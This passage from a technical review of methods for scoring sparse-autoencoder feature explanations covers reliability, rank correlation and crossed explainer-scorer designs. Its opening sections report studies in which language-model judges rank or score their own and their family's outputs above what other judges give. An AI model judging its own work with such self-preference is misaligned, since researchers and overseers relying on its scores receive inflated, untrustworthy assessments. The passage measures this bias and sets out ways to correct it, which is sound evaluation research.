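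Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a larger effect with newer models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For model $j$ and question $q$, let $r_{kqj}$ be the rank that judge $k$ gives to the model's answer, with 1 the best. The bias is

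$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

or the average rank from the seven outside judges minus the rank from the answer's own author. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average. The bias was positive for all eight and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This preference also extends to models from the same family. Judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Because this average includes each model's judgment of its own answer, Ansari and colleagues say it can't show whether the other family member has a preference too. But if that member had judged like an outsider, the average would have been about 0.6. If both averages weight all judges equally, together they imply that a model places its own answer about 1.4 positions higher than outsiders do, and its relative's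 answer about 1.2 positions higher. Using a sibling model as the scorer would then remove little of the problem.

Their other measures show how easily the wrong statistic can hide the bias. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30% of competing answers because its answers were weak, yet it still placed them 0.73 positions higher than outsiders did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but its bias was only 0.97 positions because outsiders already placed its answers at about 2.0, which limited the bias to about 1.0.

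Hiding the authors' names did not remove the bias, which was 1.24 positions on 200 questions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not establish whether the authors or the outsiders were closer to medical opinion.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that process images and text write captions for 4,500 images and score all the captions, including their own. Each model scored every caption with and without human reference captions, for a total of 1.3 million scores. They rescaled each judge's average scores to a common mean and spread, then did the same across the 12 judges for each caption writer. After this rescaling, every model scored its own captions higher than the average judge did. With reference captions, the models' rescaled scores for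 their own captions ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B.

These values are in standard deviations among the judges, so they don't show how many points InternVL added on the scoring scale. With 12 judges, the largest possible value is $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, so 3.02 means that nearly all the disagreement about InternVL's captions came from InternVL itself. Koyama and colleagues also found signs that related models score one another's captions higher. Among four models built on Qwen, nine of the 12 such scores were above average.

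In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives and wrote a caption mentioning a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges gave the caption less than their usual score. Gemini gave it 1.000, the maximum, though its average for its own captions was 0.761. This looks like a blind spot, since the same misreading of the image would explain both the caption and the score.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a judge's bias as the rate at which it picks its own answer over a rival's, minus the rate at which a panel of three other models picks that answer. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test items. Larger judges were much less biased. Llama 3.1 70B had a bias of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters had 2.1, compared with 41.7 for the 0.5-billion version.

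Unreliable judging could produce much of this pattern without any self-preference. Suppose the panel picks a tiny model's answers over a much stronger model's 5% of the time. If the tiny model judged the same pairs at random, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time and show a bias of 45 points. The small Qwen model's answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B, so its 41.7 points may come mostly from random choices.

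In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both competitors' answers in the same style. The bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 3.3 to 1.4. Some of this drop may reflect noise, since rewriting can make two answers more alike in quality and so bring the panel's verdict closer to 50%. But the drop suggests that style accounts for part of the preference and content for the rest.

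Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no family effect. Three models answered health questions in Indian languages, and two of them also served as judges. For each question, the researchers measured how far a judge's score for an answer lay from the judge's average for all three answers. They then subtracted the same quantity for the human raters and for the other judges. The remaining difference for a judge's own family was at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction, with $p$ at least 0.58. Ranks from 1 to 8 have a standard deviation of 2.3, so the 1.22 positions in the medical study are roughly comparable to 0.5 standard deviations.

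The test covers only two families, and the judges were poor at the task. Their scores correlated at only 0.09 with the human ratings and had less than half the spread, so the judges barely told answers apart and had little chance to favour one. They also scored each answer on a scale, while the judges in the medical study and in the four-family panel had to rank answers or choose between them. A forced choice can make a slight preference look like a clear one. The null result shows that family preference is not universal, but it does not refute the positive findings.

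Mukherjee and colleagues also found that models from different families can share blind spots. When model judges chose between two answers, they agreed with one another more than with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.445 versus 0.128). In each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two models came from different developers. A scorer from another family may therefore share the explainer's mistakes.

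### What one scorer shows about two explainers

Puri and colleagues compared explainers in FADE. GPT-4o mini evaluated all the explanations, including its own. The table gives the average scores for the four strongest explainers.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Responsiveness | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
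| Purity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o mini's explanations scored 0.04 higher than Llama 70B's on clarity and tied with them on responsiveness and purity. Of the three measures, only clarity uses test texts written by the evaluating model, so it can be affected more when the explainer and scorer interpret an explanation the same way. For example, GPT-4o mini might describe the "stop" feature as "expressions of persistence" and then, as the scorer, illustrate that phrase with "we won't stop" because it already associates the two. Another model might write "she kept trying", which does not activate the feature. The explanation would then get a higher clarity score from GPT-4o mini than from the other model.

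There are other possible causes. Clarity moves more than the other measures when explanations improve in ordinary ways. Showing the explainer 20 solved examples instead of none raised clarity by 0.08, responsiveness by 0.05 and purity by 0.03. GPT-4o mini may write slightly more precise explanations than Llama 70B, which ran in compressed form. Puri and colleagues also refined their explanation prompt using FADE's own results, so the prompt may suit models that resemble the evaluator.

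A preference for wording is unlikely to cause the clarity gap, because the feature's activations decide the score. Such a preference would also have little effect on faithfulness. Let $R$ be the share of outputs in which the judge finds the concept when the feature is amplified, and $R_0$ the share when it is switched off. The faithfulness score is $(R - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$ for the setting with the largest $R$. If a judge who likes the description wrongly finds the concept in a share $\delta$ of the outputs without it, the numerator and denominator both shrink by the factor $1 - \delta$, and the score stays the same.

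In the second comparison of explainers, by van der Ben and colleagues, Gemini Flash scored its own explanations and GPT-4o mini's explanations of the same features. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A correlation of 1 means that changing the explainer doesn't change any feature's score.

| Metric | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
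|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.85) | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.89) |
| Simulation | 0.57 (0.36 to 0.73) | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.62) |
| Purity | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.63) | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.44) |
| Fuzzing | 0.30 (−0.13 to 0.65) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.37) |

Average detection scores were similar for the two explainers, while absolute simulation scores varied considerably. Detection scores mostly stay the same when the explainer changes, but fuzzing scores mostly do not.

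Neither the similar averages nor the correlations measure an own-family advantage. If Gemini gives its own explanations and GPT-4o mini's the same average score, the two sets may be equally good, or GPT-4o mini's may be better and Gemini's own-family advantage may make up the difference. The intraclass correlation barely changes if the advantage is the same for every feature. Suppose scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the scorer adds 0.03 to the score of each of its own explanations. If nothing else differed, the correlation would fall only from 1 to 0.98, but 0.03 is enough to reverse many comparisons between explainers.

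The problem is the same in both studies. Write the score that scorer $j$ gives to explainer $i$ as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma \cdot [\,i \text{ and } j \text{ from the same family}\,]$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ the quality of the explainer, $b_j$ the general level of the scorer and $\gamma$ the own-family advantage. The term in square brackets is 1 for relatives and 0 otherwise. With a single scorer from explainer A's family, the gap between explainers A and B is $(a_A - a_B) + \gamma$. This is one number for two unknowns, and more features or more test texts only make that number more precise. The gap of 0.04 in clarity could be all quality, all advantage, or a large advantage that more than makes up for worse explanations.

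An explainer can also be fitted to a scorer from a different model family. Choi and colleagues trained their explainer on the descriptions that scored best with their simulator. When Puri and colleagues evaluated the resulting descriptions, many features had low purity despite high simulation scores. Among the tenth of features with the best simulation scores, they found only marginal gains in clarity and responsiveness, and worse purity. A comparison that uses the same simulator would favour this explainer largely because of how it was trained, rather than because of who developed the models.

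### Crossing explainers with scorers

To separate explanation quality from the own-family advantage, a researcher has every scorer score every explainer's explanations, using the same features, test texts, prompts and protocol. Two model families are enough for a basic version, shown here with invented detection scores.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Explainer B | 0.72 | 0.72 |

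A researcher who used only scorer A would report that explainer A leads by 0.08. Under scorer B, the lead shrinks to 0.02. The own-family advantage is the average of the two same-family cells minus the average of the other two:

$$\gamma = \frac{(0.80 + 0.72) - (0.74 + 0.72)}{2} = 0.03$$

If the advantage is equally large in both families, scorer A adds 0.03 to A's lead and scorer B subtracts 0.03 from it. The difference in quality is then 0.05, halfway between the two leads.

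Having each family score only the other's explanations saves money and avoids own-family scores, but the scores being compared then come from different scorers. A's explanations would get 0.74 from scorer B, and B's would get 0.72 from scorer A. Because scorer B is stricter by 0.03 on average, A's lead would come out at 0.02 instead of 0.05.

The medical study shows how much a scorer's level can matter. On its five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Ranks are comparable between judges because every judge assigns the same eight. Points are not comparable in this way, and neither are detection and simulation scores, so the scorer's level has to be removed, as it is in the formula for $\gamma$.

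With only two families, we can calculate the sum of their advantages, 0.06, but not how much belongs to each. If only scorer A favours its own family, A's true lead is 0.02, and if only scorer B does, it is 0.08. A scorer from a third family can show how the sum divides. If scorer C puts A ahead by 0.05, each family has an advantage of 0.03. If it puts A ahead by 0.02, the whole 0.06 belongs to family A. This assumes that C is equally distant from both families, which is doubtful if, for instance, its developer trained it on A's outputs.

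The comparisons of feature explanations by Puri, van der Ben, Paulo, Choi and their colleagues do not complete this grid for two families. Choi and colleagues compared two simulators, but both were Llama models. Paulo and colleagues come closest. Their median fuzzing scores were 0.76 for Llama 70B scoring its own explanations, 0.75 for Llama scoring Claude's, and 0.76 for Claude, probably scoring Llama's. The missing cell is Claude scoring its own explanations. A score of 0.75 there would mean no own-family advantage, and 0.81 would mean an advantage of 0.03.

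A researcher can fill in a grid for two explainers as follows:

1. Give both explainers the same activating texts for the same features and the same instructions.
2. Have both scorers score both sets of explanations on one shared draw of test texts.
3. For each feature, calculate $\gamma$ from its four scores.
4. Average these values over the features, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of features to get the standard error.

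The number of features needed to detect an advantage depends on how much the scorers disagree. In Chen's comparison of simulators on OpenAI's neurons, the difference between two simulators' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12 across neurons. If this holds for both sets of explanations, and the differences are independent, the standard deviation of $\gamma$ is about 0.085. Detecting an advantage of 0.03 four times out of five then takes about 63 features, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 560. Detecting the small gaps between explainers may take more features than detecting the advantage.

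Using fuzzing to score two sets of explanations for 300 features, with 200 texts each, would cost about $75 per scorer at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices, which is little compared with the cost of labelling a whole SAE.

If the grid shows an advantage, a second run can help find its cause. The researcher has a model from a third family rewrite all the explanations in one plain style, as Chen and colleagues did with answers, and then scores them again. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from the wording, whereas an advantage that remains came from the content, through a reading or blind spot that the explainer and scorer share. This check should use detection or simulation, because rephrasing an explanation is enough to change its fuzzing score a lot.

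To tell a shared reading from a blind spot, someone has to read the explanations for the features with the largest advantage. If "greetings" turns out to mean English greetings, adding "English" makes the explanation clear to every scorer, but if "past participles" turns out to mean past-tense verbs, the explanation needs correcting.

A researcher who can use only one scorer should choose it from a model family that wrote none of the explanations. This keeps the own-family advantage out of the comparison between explainers, though it does not measure that advantage. However, if one known model will do all the later reading of the explanations, that model is the right scorer even if it also wrote them, because it will still be able to infer whatever it alone can infer from them when they are used.

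## Testing whether rankings survive a change of scorer

A researcher who switches to a new scorer often wants to keep conclusions reached with the old one, such as a list of the best-explained features or a judgment about which explainer is better. These conclusions still hold if the new scorer moves all the scores up or down together, but some may fail if it changes their order. Some changes in order come from the choice of test texts, because even the same scorer ranks features differently when the texts change.

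### When a new scorer changes the order

If a scorer flips the same share of its verdicts on every feature, every feature's balanced accuracy moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the share differs between features. A feature that an error-free scorer would put at 0.90 scores 0.74 when the scorer flips 20% of its verdicts. A feature that should be at 0.80 scores 0.77 when the scorer flips only 5%, so it ranks above the better feature.

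Let $B_1$ be the error-free score of the better feature and $B_2$ that of the other, both above 0.5, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the scorer's error rates on them. The order reverses when

$$\frac{1-2e_1}{1-2e_2} < \frac{B_2 - 0.5}{B_1 - 0.5}$$

Suppose two features would score 0.90 and 0.80 with an error-free scorer, and the actual scorer has a 5% error rate on the lower-scoring feature. Their order reverses once its error rate on the higher-scoring feature passes 16%. If the scores are 0.82 and 0.80, the order reverses at about 8%. Scorers are therefore more likely to disagree about the order of two features when their scores are close.

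Error rates differ between features because some explanations, such as those about grammatical patterns, are harder to apply than others. A different threshold for counting a text as a match can also reorder features.

A scorer with the same error rate on every feature preserves their order only on average. With a limited number of texts, chance can swap two features, and a higher error rate makes this more likely because it narrows the gap between their expected scores. Suppose two features should score 0.85 and 0.80, and each is tested on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. An error-free scorer puts them in the wrong order about 9% of the time, while a scorer that flips 20% of its verdicts on both does so about 26% of the time.

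### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The table gives invented scores for five features from two scorers.

| Feature | Scorer C | Scorer D | Rank under C | Rank under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.92 | 0.74 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.77 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 0.78 | 0.69 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.58 | 4 | 5 |
| T | 0.61 | 0.60 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, and none of the $n$ features are tied, it is

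$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four features move by one place, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.80$. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Tied features each get the average of the ranks they share, and $\rho$ is then computed as the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

The intraclass correlation uses the scores themselves and has two forms that researchers can easily confuse. Let $\sigma_f^2$ be the variance due to stable differences between features, $\sigma_s^2$ the variance due to differences in the scorers' levels, and $\sigma_e^2$ the rest. Then

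$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

For the table, agreement is 0.60 and consistency is 0.83. Agreement is lower because scorer D is stricter by about 0.10 on average. Agreement is the right measure for someone who will apply one threshold to scores from both scorers, while consistency suits someone who only needs the order.

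Neither measure gives special weight to the top of the list, which is the part people use when they pick features to study. For that, a researcher can compare the two sets of top-$k$ features, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Van der Ben and colleagues divide it by the value expected when both sets are random choices from $N$ features, and call the result the lift:

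$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k} \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J}{J_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose two scorers each rank the same 250 features, and their top tens share six. The two lists contain 14 different features, so their Jaccard similarity is $J = 6/14 = 0.43$. Random rankings would give about $10/490 = 0.02$, so the lift over chance is about 21.

A lift is easy to overrate. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a lift of 2 as the threshold for a pass, but with 250 features, a single feature shared by two top tens gives 2.6. Two random top tens share at least one feature about a third of the time. The largest possible lift also depends on the size of the lists, so lifts for different $k$ aren't comparable. With 250 features, it is 49 for two top tens and 24 for two top twenties. The number of shared features is clearer and should appear beside the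 lift.

All of these measures mix the effect of the scorer with random error in the scores. The reliability of a scorer's scores is the correlation between the scores it gives the same features on two draws. If two scorers have reliabilities $r_{CC}$ and $r_{DD}$ and their scores correlate at $r_{CD}$, the standard correction for random error estimates the correlation between their error-free scores as

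$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{CD}}{\sqrt{r_{CC}\,r_{DD}}}$$

If two scorers have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.60 to $0.60/\sqrt{0.56} = 0.80$. Scorers that agreed perfectly apart from random error would have reached only 0.75, so random error accounts for most of the gap between 0.60 and 1. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations.

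The correction assumes that the two scorers' errors are independent, but they are not if both scorers judge the same texts. If the texts drawn for a feature include, say, many borderline cases, both scores fall and the scorers seem to agree. The corrected value is then too high and can even exceed 1. A researcher can avoid this by correlating scorer C's scores on one draw with scorer D's scores on another.

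More texts raise the reliability. If it is $r$ now, using $m$ times as many texts of the same kind should raise it to

$$\frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}$$

so a reliability of 0.70 becomes about 0.90 with four times as many texts.

### Evidence from pairs of scorers

Few studies report how two scorers rank the same features. EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores correlate across scorers of different sizes, but it shows this in a plot and gives no coefficient. A researcher can see from a plot that a small scorer is not useless, but not how many of the top features would change with a different scorer.

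The 100-feature comparison by Paulo and colleagues gives indirect evidence. Claude's simulation scores had a correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores, compared with 0.69 for Llama 70B's. If Claude's simulations differ from Llama's only in having less random error, the ratio of the two correlations is the square root of the ratio of the reliabilities. Claude's simulation scores would then be about 18% more reliable, for example with a reliability of 0.83 instead of 0.70.

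If the scorers differed only in random error, the correlations with the other scoring methods should rise by the same factor. Instead, they rose by about the same absolute amount, which multiplied the correlation by 1.2 for detection and 1.5 for embedding scoring. With 100 features, a small correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference between these factors may be due to chance.

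We can also infer little from these figures about how the two simulators' rankings compare. When one set of scores correlates at 0.69 with Llama's and 0.75 with Claude's, the correlation between Llama's and Claude's can be anything from 0.04 to nearly 1. A value near the low end is implausible for two capable models doing the same task, but a moderate value such as 0.6 is consistent with the published numbers.

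A more direct estimate comes from the comparison of simulators on OpenAI's neurons. Chen gives the standard error of the mean score over 400 neurons for Jev (0.009), for GPT-4 (0.010) and for the difference between them (0.0061). Multiplying by $\sqrt{400}$ gives standard deviations of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.122, and the correlation between the two simulators' scores follows:

$$r = \frac{0.18^2 + 0.20^2 - 0.122^2}{2 \times 0.18 \times 0.20} = 0.80$$

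Given the rounding in the published figures, the correlation is between roughly 0.78 and 0.82. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.80 would mean that the two simulators ranked about one pair of neurons in five in opposite orders. The few neurons with high scores count more heavily in this correlation, so the rank correlation may be lower. Using the same texts for both simulators raises the correlation, while random error lowers it.

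For comparison, fuzzing and detection scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 on the 800 explanations that Paulo and colleagues scored with Llama 70B alone. The comparison is loose because the features and explanations differ from OpenAI's, but it suggests that changing the scorer may affect rankings less than changing the protocol.

Neuronpedia publishes the individual answers of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B for the 500 random features discussed earlier, so anyone could easily get more direct evidence by computing the rank correlation between the two scorers. With only 25 texts per feature, though, much of the disagreement would be noise.

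### How much the order changes with the same scorer

A change of scorer matters only if it reorders features more than a new draw does. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the effect of new draws and of other pipeline choices, but always used Gemini Flash as the scorer. Their results therefore give the noise floor for that scorer but can't be used to compare scorers.

They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment, from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each draw, they picked 10 texts at random from a feature's 100 most strongly activating texts, each 32 tokens long, and they repeated this five times. They also generated a new explanation for each draw, so both the explanation and the test texts vary between draws. In a separate experiment, they explained and scored the same features on four collections of text: the Pile (a mixed collection the SAEs were trained on), C4 (general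 web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. The table gives the intraclass correlations.

| Metric | New draw, Pythia | New draw, Apertus | New corpus, Pythia | New corpus, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

All of these are below 0.50, which counts as poor on the scale they use. Simulation and purity scores from one draw barely predict the scores from another.

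For the draws they used a form of the intraclass correlation that counts a change in level as instability, and the level did change. Their paper describes mean scores as stable across most conditions, but its appendix gives these averages for the five draws:

| Average score | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
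| Simulation, Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.554 | 0.623 | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.559 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.398 | 0.283 |

Independent random draws can't explain why the simulation average moves from 0.52 to −0.12, because an average over more than 200 features has a standard error of about 0.02. The average also changes in nearly the same way across draws for two unrelated models. A likely cause is a shared random seed. If draw 4 took texts of the same ranks in the same order for every feature, anything in that order that misleads the scorer would affect all features at once.

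The shared shift also explains part of the paper's most striking example. Feature 2208 of the Pythia SAE got nearly the same explanation (about algebraic equations and variable assignments) in all five draws, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Four of these scores are within 0.1 of the average over all features in the same draw.

The order of the features still changes when the shift is removed. A rough calculation from the published averages, spreads and intraclass correlations gives a consistency of about 0.12 for simulation on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The top-ten lists also changed between draws, with a lift of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. Given the number of features in these experiments, two draws shared fewer than one top-ten feature on average. Fuzzing did best, with two or three shared features.

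Simulation rankings are unstable partly because each score is a correlation over only ten numbers. The scorer predicts one number for each of ten texts, although the paper describes simulation as a prediction for each token. When an explanation has no predictive value, such a correlation has a standard error of about 0.33. Within each draw, the scores' standard deviation across features was 0.21 to 0.35, so noise alone could produce most of the spread. The texts also all come from the feature's top 100, so the scorer has to tell strongly activating texts from slightly less strongly activating ones, and explanations rarely contain information about that.

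Detection has a different weakness in that many features get the same score. A score from 10 activating and 10 non-activating texts can only change in steps of 0.05, and the scores in a draw had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Which of the tied features enter the top ten therefore depends on how the software breaks ties.

The wording of the explanations matters much less for most metrics, with fuzzing the exception. In the paraphrasing experiment of van der Ben and colleagues, the intraclass correlation for simulation was 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus, and for detection it was 0.82 and 0.93. The lift for detection on Pythia was 43, which means that two top-ten lists shared about nine features. So the instability between draws comes mainly from the texts, even though each draw also had a new explanation.

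A ranking can change with the corpus for legitimate reasons. On the Pile, the explainer labeled one Pythia feature as descriptions of products, services or technical processes, and the label scored 0.81 in simulation. On Wikipedia, the label became "disclosures, revelations, or directives" and the score fell to 0.44. The feature may do different things in the two kinds of text. Such a difference is less likely to explain changes between the Pile and C4, which both contain mostly general text, but van der Ben and colleagues report that rankings were unstable between those two as well.

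Other designs give a much lower noise floor. In Chen's test of 49 SAE features, Jev predicted an activation for every token in both activating and random texts. Splitting each feature's texts into halves, with the same explanations used for both, gave ceilings for the rank correlation of 0.925 on Neuronpedia's stored texts and 0.888 on web text. The noise floor depends on the protocol, the number of texts and how they were chosen, so a researcher can't borrow one from another study.

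Changing the texts can also reorder the same 49 features beyond noise. Jev's scores on the two sets of texts had a rank correlation of 0.73, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.87. Treating the ceilings as reliabilities gives a corrected value of 0.81. The sets differ in text length and in the share of activating texts, and either difference could explain the reordering.

Chen's test did not show that the position clue in the stored texts caused the reordering. This is weak evidence that the clue was harmless, because the test is not sensitive. On artificial rankings that mixed the position clue with the web-text scores, the test detected the clue only when its weight reached 0.6, so it would miss a smaller distortion.

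### Choosing the best explanation of one feature

Ranking explanations of a single feature is harder than ranking features, because the explanations usually differ less. Chen had Jev score all 105 of Neuronpedia's explanations for the 49 features on both the stored texts and the web text. Most features had two explanations. The same explanation scored highest on both sets for 36 features, while choosing at random would have given a match for about 23 or 24.

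The winning explanation differed between the two sets of texts for 13 features, or 27%. When Chen split each set into random halves, the winner differed between halves for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other. Between half of one set and half of the other, it differed for 29%. Changing the kind of text therefore had no visible effect beyond the variation between smaller samples of the same kind.

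If all features are equally hard, a disagreement rate of 29% on features with two explanations means that each half picks the explanation Jev would prefer in the long run about 82% of the time. With this much noise, a test can detect the effect of changing the scorer only if that effect is large. A second scorer that disagreed with Jev on about 30% of the features might have the same long-run preferences.

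When a procedure generates several explanations for a feature and keeps the one that scores best on ten texts, much of the apparent improvement comes from picking an explanation that scored well by chance. Computing the final score on newly drawn texts removes that bias, but only using more texts will improve the choice of explanation.

### Ranking SAEs

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared how much scores vary with the pipeline and with the type of SAE. They scored three types of SAE for each model: the standard type described earlier; BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features active per token; and Matryoshka, which learns nested sets of features of increasing size. They then fitted a statistical model that splits the variance of the scores by source.

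Corpus, draw, explainer and paraphrase together accounted for at least 85% of the variance in every case. The type of SAE accounted for 0 to 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. The figures in the paper's main text differ slightly from those in its appendix. For example, the draw's share of simulation variance on Pythia is 59% in the main text and 50% in the appendix. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that pipeline choices explain more of the variance than architecture does.

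The percentages are limited evidence for two reasons. They add up to about 100% without any share for differences between features, so they show the relative size of each source of variation but don't measure how noisy a score is. They also compare four pipeline choices with only one difference between SAEs, and the three SAE types may be about equally interpretable.

A pipeline choice matters for a comparison of SAEs if it affects them unequally. If draw 4 lowers every simulation score by 0.3, two SAEs scored on draw 4 keep their order, but one scored on draw 4 and one scored on draw 2 might not. On Pythia, with everything else fixed, the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.602 in simulation and the standard one 0.756, a gap of five standard errors with about 250 features each. In detection, Matryoshka was slightly ahead, 0.678 to 0.658, so the ranking can depend on the protocol.

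More worryingly, one SAE on Apertus got very different average simulation scores in two experiments. The BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.508 in the architecture comparison, where the Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.675. The same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.672 in the explainer experiment, with the same explainer, scorer and corpus. The difference between the two runs of one SAE was about as large as the difference between the two SAEs. The two runs probably used different features, and perhaps different rules about how many activating texts a feature needed, but a reader comparing published averages would not know that.

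### Running the test

To separate the effect of the scorer from noise, a researcher needs two scorers, C and D, and two draws:

1. Take at least 250 features and fix one explanation for each, word for word.
2. For each feature, draw two separate sets of test texts by the same rule, with a different random seed for every feature.
3. Have both scorers score both sets, which gives four scores per feature.
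4. Correlate scorer C's scores on the two sets, and do the same for scorer D. These two correlations are the reliabilities.
5. Correlate C's scores on set 1 with D's on set 2, and C's on set 2 with D's on set 1, and average the two results.
6. Divide this average by the square root of the product of the reliabilities.

If the result of step 5 is about as high as the reliabilities, changing the scorer reorders the features no more than a new draw does. In the worked example, new draws alone limit the correlation to 0.75, and changing the scorer lowers it to 0.60, so the scorer adds to the reordering. The corrected value of 0.80 means that the rankings from C and D still agree on most of what each scorer measures reliably. Resampling the features gives an interval for the corrected value. A correlation of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.09 with 50 features and about 0.04 with 250.

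When the reliabilities are very low, the test can't show whether rankings survive a change of scorer. Simulation on Pythia has an estimated consistency of 0.12, so even two identical scorers would correlate at only 0.12, and dividing by such a small number makes the corrected value meaningless. By the formula for longer tests, reaching a consistency of 0.70 would take about 170 texts per feature instead of 10.

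Each kind of ranking needs its own version of the comparison, because a scorer can preserve one and change another.

| What is ranked | Change with a new draw | Change with a new scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Rank correlation and shared top-$k$ features, same scorer, two draws | The same measures, two scorers on different draws |
| Rival explanations of a feature | Share of features whose best explanation changes between draws | Share whose best explanation changes between scorers on different draws |
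| Explainers | Gap between their average scores on each draw | The same gap under the other scorer |
| SAEs | Gap between their average scores on each draw, with new features each time | The same gap under the other scorer |

Comparing rival explanations changes step 1, because every candidate has to go through all four runs. A candidate that wins all four is a safe choice. If the winner changes between draws under the same scorer, the candidates are too close to separate, and a researcher can keep the shorter or clearer one.

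A comparison of two explainers should use the same features and texts for both, so that the gap between their scores is an average of paired differences. Two draws of texts and two scorers give four gaps. If all four have the same sign and nearly the same size, the ranking does not depend on the scorer. If the sign changes only when the scorer changes, a scorer may be favoring explanations written by a model from its own family. Scoring each explainer's explanations with each scorer can test for this.

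SAEs have no features in common, so their average scores also depend on which features the researcher sampled. With 250 features per SAE and a standard deviation of 0.3 in simulation scores, the gap between two averages has a standard error of 0.027, so a gap of 0.05 is barely distinguishable from chance. Repeating the comparison with newly sampled features shows this variation directly.

The second draw takes little extra compute in the yes-or-no protocols. If changing the scorer does change the ranking, the explanations to read first are those of the 20 or so features that moved furthest in both comparisons of step 5.

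## Comparing and reporting scores made with different scorers

A researcher who can run two scorers on the same features can measure how far they disagree. Someone comparing two published papers usually has only two average scores, often from different scorers, test texts and even formulas.

### Which scorers published work uses

Practice varies across recent work. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs with transcoders, which learn to reproduce the output of one part of a language model from that part's input. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of eight measures for comparing SAEs, including an interpretability score. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations written in a small formal language, in which `[:symbol 54:]` stands for the exact string "54". *DECODE*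 (2026) looks for the causes of failed explanations. The table also includes van der Ben and colleagues' study of pipeline choices and the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores.

| Work | Scorer and version | Explainer | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose | Llama 3.1 70B | Same model | Fuzzing and detection on 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts; simulation on the 50 activating ones |
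| Karvonen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Same model | Detection on 14 texts, scored by plain accuracy |
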